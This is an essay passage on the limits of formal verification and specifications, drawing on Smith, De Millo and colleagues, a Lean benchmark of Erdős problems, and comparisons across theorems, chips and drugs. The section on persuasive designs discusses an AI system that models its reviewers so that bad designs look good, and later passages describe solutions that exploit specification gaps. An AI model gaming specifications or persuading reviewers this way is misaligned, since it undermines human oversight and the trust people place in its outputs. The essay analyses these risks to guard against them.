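Smith (1985) made an early version of the argument in *The Limits of Correctness*, presented at a physicians' congress on preventing nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large group of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The radar was detecting its own signals reflected off the risen moon, which its designers had not foreseen. The people assessing the threat doubted the warning because international tension was not especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

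Smith saw no reason to think that proving the warning program correct would have prevented the false alarm. A program works from a model of the world, and people write its specification from the same model. The proof shows that the program matches the specification, but not that the model matches the world. If the model includes missiles but not the moon, the program can match its specification perfectly and both can still be wrong. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such proofs "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

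Smith gave the example of a program that factors a number C. The specification asks for two numbers, A and B, with A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C meets it, so for 14 the answer is 1 and 14. If the specification rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Smith stopped there, but one could keep adding requirements. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 still allows 4 and 3.5. Requiring whole numbers as well leaves a prime such as 13 with no answer.

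Physical products are harder to specify. Smith imagined ordering a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6°C, uses at most 200 watts and holds half a cubic metre. The buyer would expect it not to weigh a ton or fling projectiles when someone opens the door, but no contract could list every such expectation. The temperature rule is also too strict, because even a good refrigerator would exceed 6°C if a customer ran a toaster inside.

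The false alarm is good evidence that designers overlook conditions, but it does little to show that people need to understand a system to catch its mistakes, because the reasons Smith gives for doubting the report had nothing to do with radar or the moon.

Smith also limited his argument in two ways. He thought the gap between model and world was much less of a problem in mathematics, where the subject matter is itself abstract. And he thought people trust programs mainly because they have been used in the real setting, not because anyone understands them. In his view, a proof could at best add some assurance, and a simulation could not replace real use because it relied on the same kind of model. The United States was then planning missile defences, and he worried that nobody could ever test them in a real war.

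### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) objected to relying on unread proofs. They argued that a proof alone does little to make people confident in a theorem. Confidence grows as mathematicians explain the proof to colleagues, restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use the result elsewhere. They imagined a 20,000-line proof that a 300-line program was correct. Nobody would read it, so it could never earn trust in this way.

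De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that what people want from a program is informal while its specification is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. A programmer who sees the message "VERIFIED" still does not know within what limits the program will work, or what happens beyond them. Designers who trust the message may even remove safeguards. De Millo and colleagues cited the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, who made no special provision for handling errors because verified programs should not have any.

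De Millo and colleagues considered fully automatic verification out of the question, but AI can now prove many small programs correct within minutes. Their examples of mistakes in mathematics now look like arguments for machine checking. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it was accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, an American group and a Japanese group exchanged proofs of contradictory results, and neither could find the mistake in the other's proof. A sound proof checker would have rejected an invalid step in either case if someone had written the proofs in its language. But it could not have helped with the informal step of writing down what people want.

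Six months later the same journal printed replies under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, accepted that there were two kinds of correctness. People can prove that a program meets its specification, but they have "no way of proving what users want". He expected verified programs to make mistakes such as sending out a check for $0.00 because their specifications didn't forbid it.

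Maurer did not think it mattered that nobody would read the proofs, since programmers trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces. The comparison works for proof checkers because people use them repeatedly on very different problems and so have many chances to find their faults. It works less well for a newly optimized design, which has no such record of use.

Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience with statistical software, also replied that users invariably notice errors in a specification very quickly, but that fixing them can mean rewriting much of the system. Users would soon notice a check issued for $0.00, but not a flaw that appears only when the moon rises in front of a particular radar.

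### Designs that persuade their reviewers

An AI system that knows what people find convincing could make human review less reliable. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine asking an advanced AI system to design a city's public transport and getting a plausible design, supported by arguments and statistics. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the design more if the system knew about transport but had no model of human judgement, because it would be less able to produce a bad design that looked good.

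Suppose one design in ten is good, and every good design looks good to the reviewers. If 1 percent of bad designs also look good by accident, 92 percent of the designs that look good are good. If the system can use information about the reviewers to make half its bad designs look good, that figure falls to 18 percent.

Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want more research on useful AI systems that do not model people, such as systems that only prove theorems. Persuasive writing is less of a concern when a proof checker decides, because it has no effect on whether the checker accepts a proof. But an AI system confined to technical subjects depends more on a complete specification. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that people usually leave out things they care about, and a system with no knowledge of people could not guess that a diet should not include 200 bouillon cubes.

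They add that avoiding models of people does not make an audit fully independent. People who keep rejecting bad designs and adjusting the system gradually select for designs whose flaws they miss.

### A short statement that experts have vetted

Mathematicians already accept some proofs before anyone has properly understood them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures, open in August 2026, that an AI system must prove or disprove in Lean. Bloom chose them from the 652 open problems on his website for their interest and difficulty. Fifty of the Lean statements came from *Formal Conjectures*. Software drafted the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each against the original problem. When a problem had several versions, he picked the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest.

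A program called Comparator accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the approved statement, with the same definitions and no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures in the main test and five across all attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that the five proofs are correct, but write that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" them. Bloom has written informal explanations as placeholders. He considers one proof particularly difficult and expects that working out its relation to earlier research will take some time. Epoch AI (2026), the research group behind the benchmark, has since listed 17 of the problems as solved, whether by people or AI.

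Accepting these proofs is reasonable because an expert can examine the whole statement. One of the five, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, is that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points, provided n is at least k. A tree is a connected graph without loops. An expert can compare that statement with its Lean version, however long the proof is. The benchmark also includes the polygon problem that AlphaEvolve exploited by crowding points together. The Lean version of that problem requires distances to be exactly equal, so the same trick would fail.

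An earlier experiment suggests that choosing the statements carefully helps. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), an AI agent tried all 353 open Erdős statements then in *Formal Conjectures* and resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine came from seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously settled only four of them. Of the other three results, one depended on what "density" meant, one covered two of a problem's three parts, and one resolved only a variant. They report no such doubts about the five results from their own benchmark. But the two groups total only 12 problems, and all three doubtful ones would fall in the first group by chance about 16 percent of the time.

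Expert review can also miss many errors. Epoch AI once reported that second reviews of a random sample from its original FrontierMath benchmark, a set of difficult questions with definite answers, had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public example in which several AI models had correctly answered a mis-stated question. In the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader reports a nonsensical formula in the first public example that apparently nobody had mentioned before, and the problem's author confirms the mistake.

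The 42 percent figure does not apply directly to Lean statements, because Lean rejects some kinds of nonsense automatically and a wrong answer key cannot affect a formal proof. Still, the difference between the two figures suggests that a single review can miss most of the errors.

### Studying the specification instead of the solution

If the flaw is in the specification, people could study the specification without reading the solution. One careful study would serve for every later solution. This works best when the specification is much shorter than the solutions, as it is for the Erdős–Sós conjecture. In his 1979 reply to De Millo and colleagues, Joshua Turner argued that a complete formal specification of a program would be about as long as the program and just as prone to errors. De Millo and colleagues mentioned that the French national railway's payroll used more than 3,000 pay rates.

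Even a short specification can be hard to check, because a missing condition is not there to read. Drela knew far more about wings than he had put into his optimizer, but he needed a series of faulty airfoils to discover which conditions he had left out. Smith likewise observed that people often find mistakes while trying to write a proof, though the finished proof does not identify them.

People can therefore read a few early solutions closely, use what they learn to repair the specification, and rely on checking for the rest. This takes much less work than understanding every solution. It is less safe if a later search is much stronger, since that search may reach a gap in the specification that the early solutions never came near.

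### When an explanation is wrong

Requiring understanding does not guarantee safety, because people accept wrong explanations. Kempe's readers believed a flawed proof for eleven years, and developers who worked with GenProg's patches showed no sign of noticing that some of the patches had removed useful features. If an AI system writes the explanation as well as the solution, Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about persuasive designs applies to the explanation too.

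But a reader can still add protection, because people and proof checkers miss different errors. People missed the invalid step in Kempe's proof, which a proof checker would have caught, but they sometimes notice when a proof answers the wrong question, which a checker always misses.

An explanation is also more trustworthy if it predicts something that people can test. Krenn and colleagues tested their explanation of the supernova detector by simulating mirrors that light could not move. This test gave much stronger grounds for believing the explanation than its plausibility alone.

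Whether it is worth having someone understand a solution depends on the cost of reading it and the damage an exploit would do. Suppose 1 percent of accepted solutions are exploits and a careful reader would catch half of them. Reading would then prevent one exploit for every 200 solutions. At $10,000 per solution, reading is worth the money only if an exploit would do more than $2 million of damage, leaving aside anything else the reader learns.

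People have sometimes relied on a method for years without understanding why it worked. De Millo and colleagues gave the example of Reverse Cuthill–McKee, which reorders large sets of equations so that computers can solve them more efficiently. Engineers knew from tests and practical use that it worked far better than the original version, long before anyone could prove why. They could see how well it performed every time they used it, and a poor ordering would mostly have wasted computer time.

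### A theorem, a chip and a drug candidate

| | Theorem | Digital chip | Drug candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How complete is the specification? | Nearly complete, if experts have vetted the statement | Precise about logic and timing, less so about surroundings | Very incomplete |
| What does an error cost? | Mostly wasted work | Replacement hardware, or an accident | Injury or death |
| Would an error show in time? | Usually, once experts study or use the result | Common errors before sale, rare ones perhaps years later | Common harms during trials, rare ones perhaps after approval |

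Checking without understanding is easiest to defend for a theorem. If the statement is famous, many people know exactly what it should mean. For example, AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Math* reports that a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, passed a check in under 48 hours. A wrong statement can mislead mathematicians, but they can usually correct the error before anyone is harmed.

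However, mathematicians often want more from a proof than certainty. De Millo and colleagues quoted Yuri Manin's view that a good proof "makes us wiser". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reported in November that mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs. If the goal is to learn why a conjecture is true, a proof that no one has read does not yet meet that goal, even when the conjecture is stated perfectly.

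A chip has too many possible inputs to check by testing alone. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie describes a British response to this problem, the VIPER microprocessor. Its developers at the Ministry of Defence tried to specify its behaviour formally and prove that the design matched the specification. For ordinary digital logic, such a proof can cover every input without anyone knowing why the parts are arranged as they are.

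The proof does not cover conditions outside the model, such as unexpected heat or radio interference. Even a perfect chip can run a warning program that mistakes the moon for missiles. Once customers have the chips, the manufacturer generally cannot rewire them. *Limiting Program Verification* (Ladkin, 1996) notes that some computer failures had causes so subtle that people discovered them only through experience. Engineers therefore have good reason to analyse how a chip works if it will control something dangerous, especially if it is an analogue chip like Thompson's.

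For a drug, nobody can write down everything a healthy body needs, and even a simple part of the problem involves choices that a proof cannot settle. Smith described a program that sets doses from a model of how the body absorbs a drug, perhaps in proportion to weight or surface area. Suppose a 70-kilogram adult needs 100 milligrams. A 20-kilogram child with the same body shape would get 29 milligrams in proportion to weight, but 43 in proportion to surface area. A proof that the program applied either formula correctly would not show which dose was right.

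A high score from a computer model is therefore only a reason to begin testing, as the 19 peptides that did not bind well showed. Drug developers test candidates in the laboratory, then in animals, and then in increasing numbers of people. These tests can justify using a drug even if nobody fully understands how it works, but they can miss rare side effects. If none of the 3,000 people in a trial has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. A trial would need about 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 person in 10,000. If doctors know what else a drug affects in the body, they can work out which rare harms to look for before enough people have taken it for those harms to appear.
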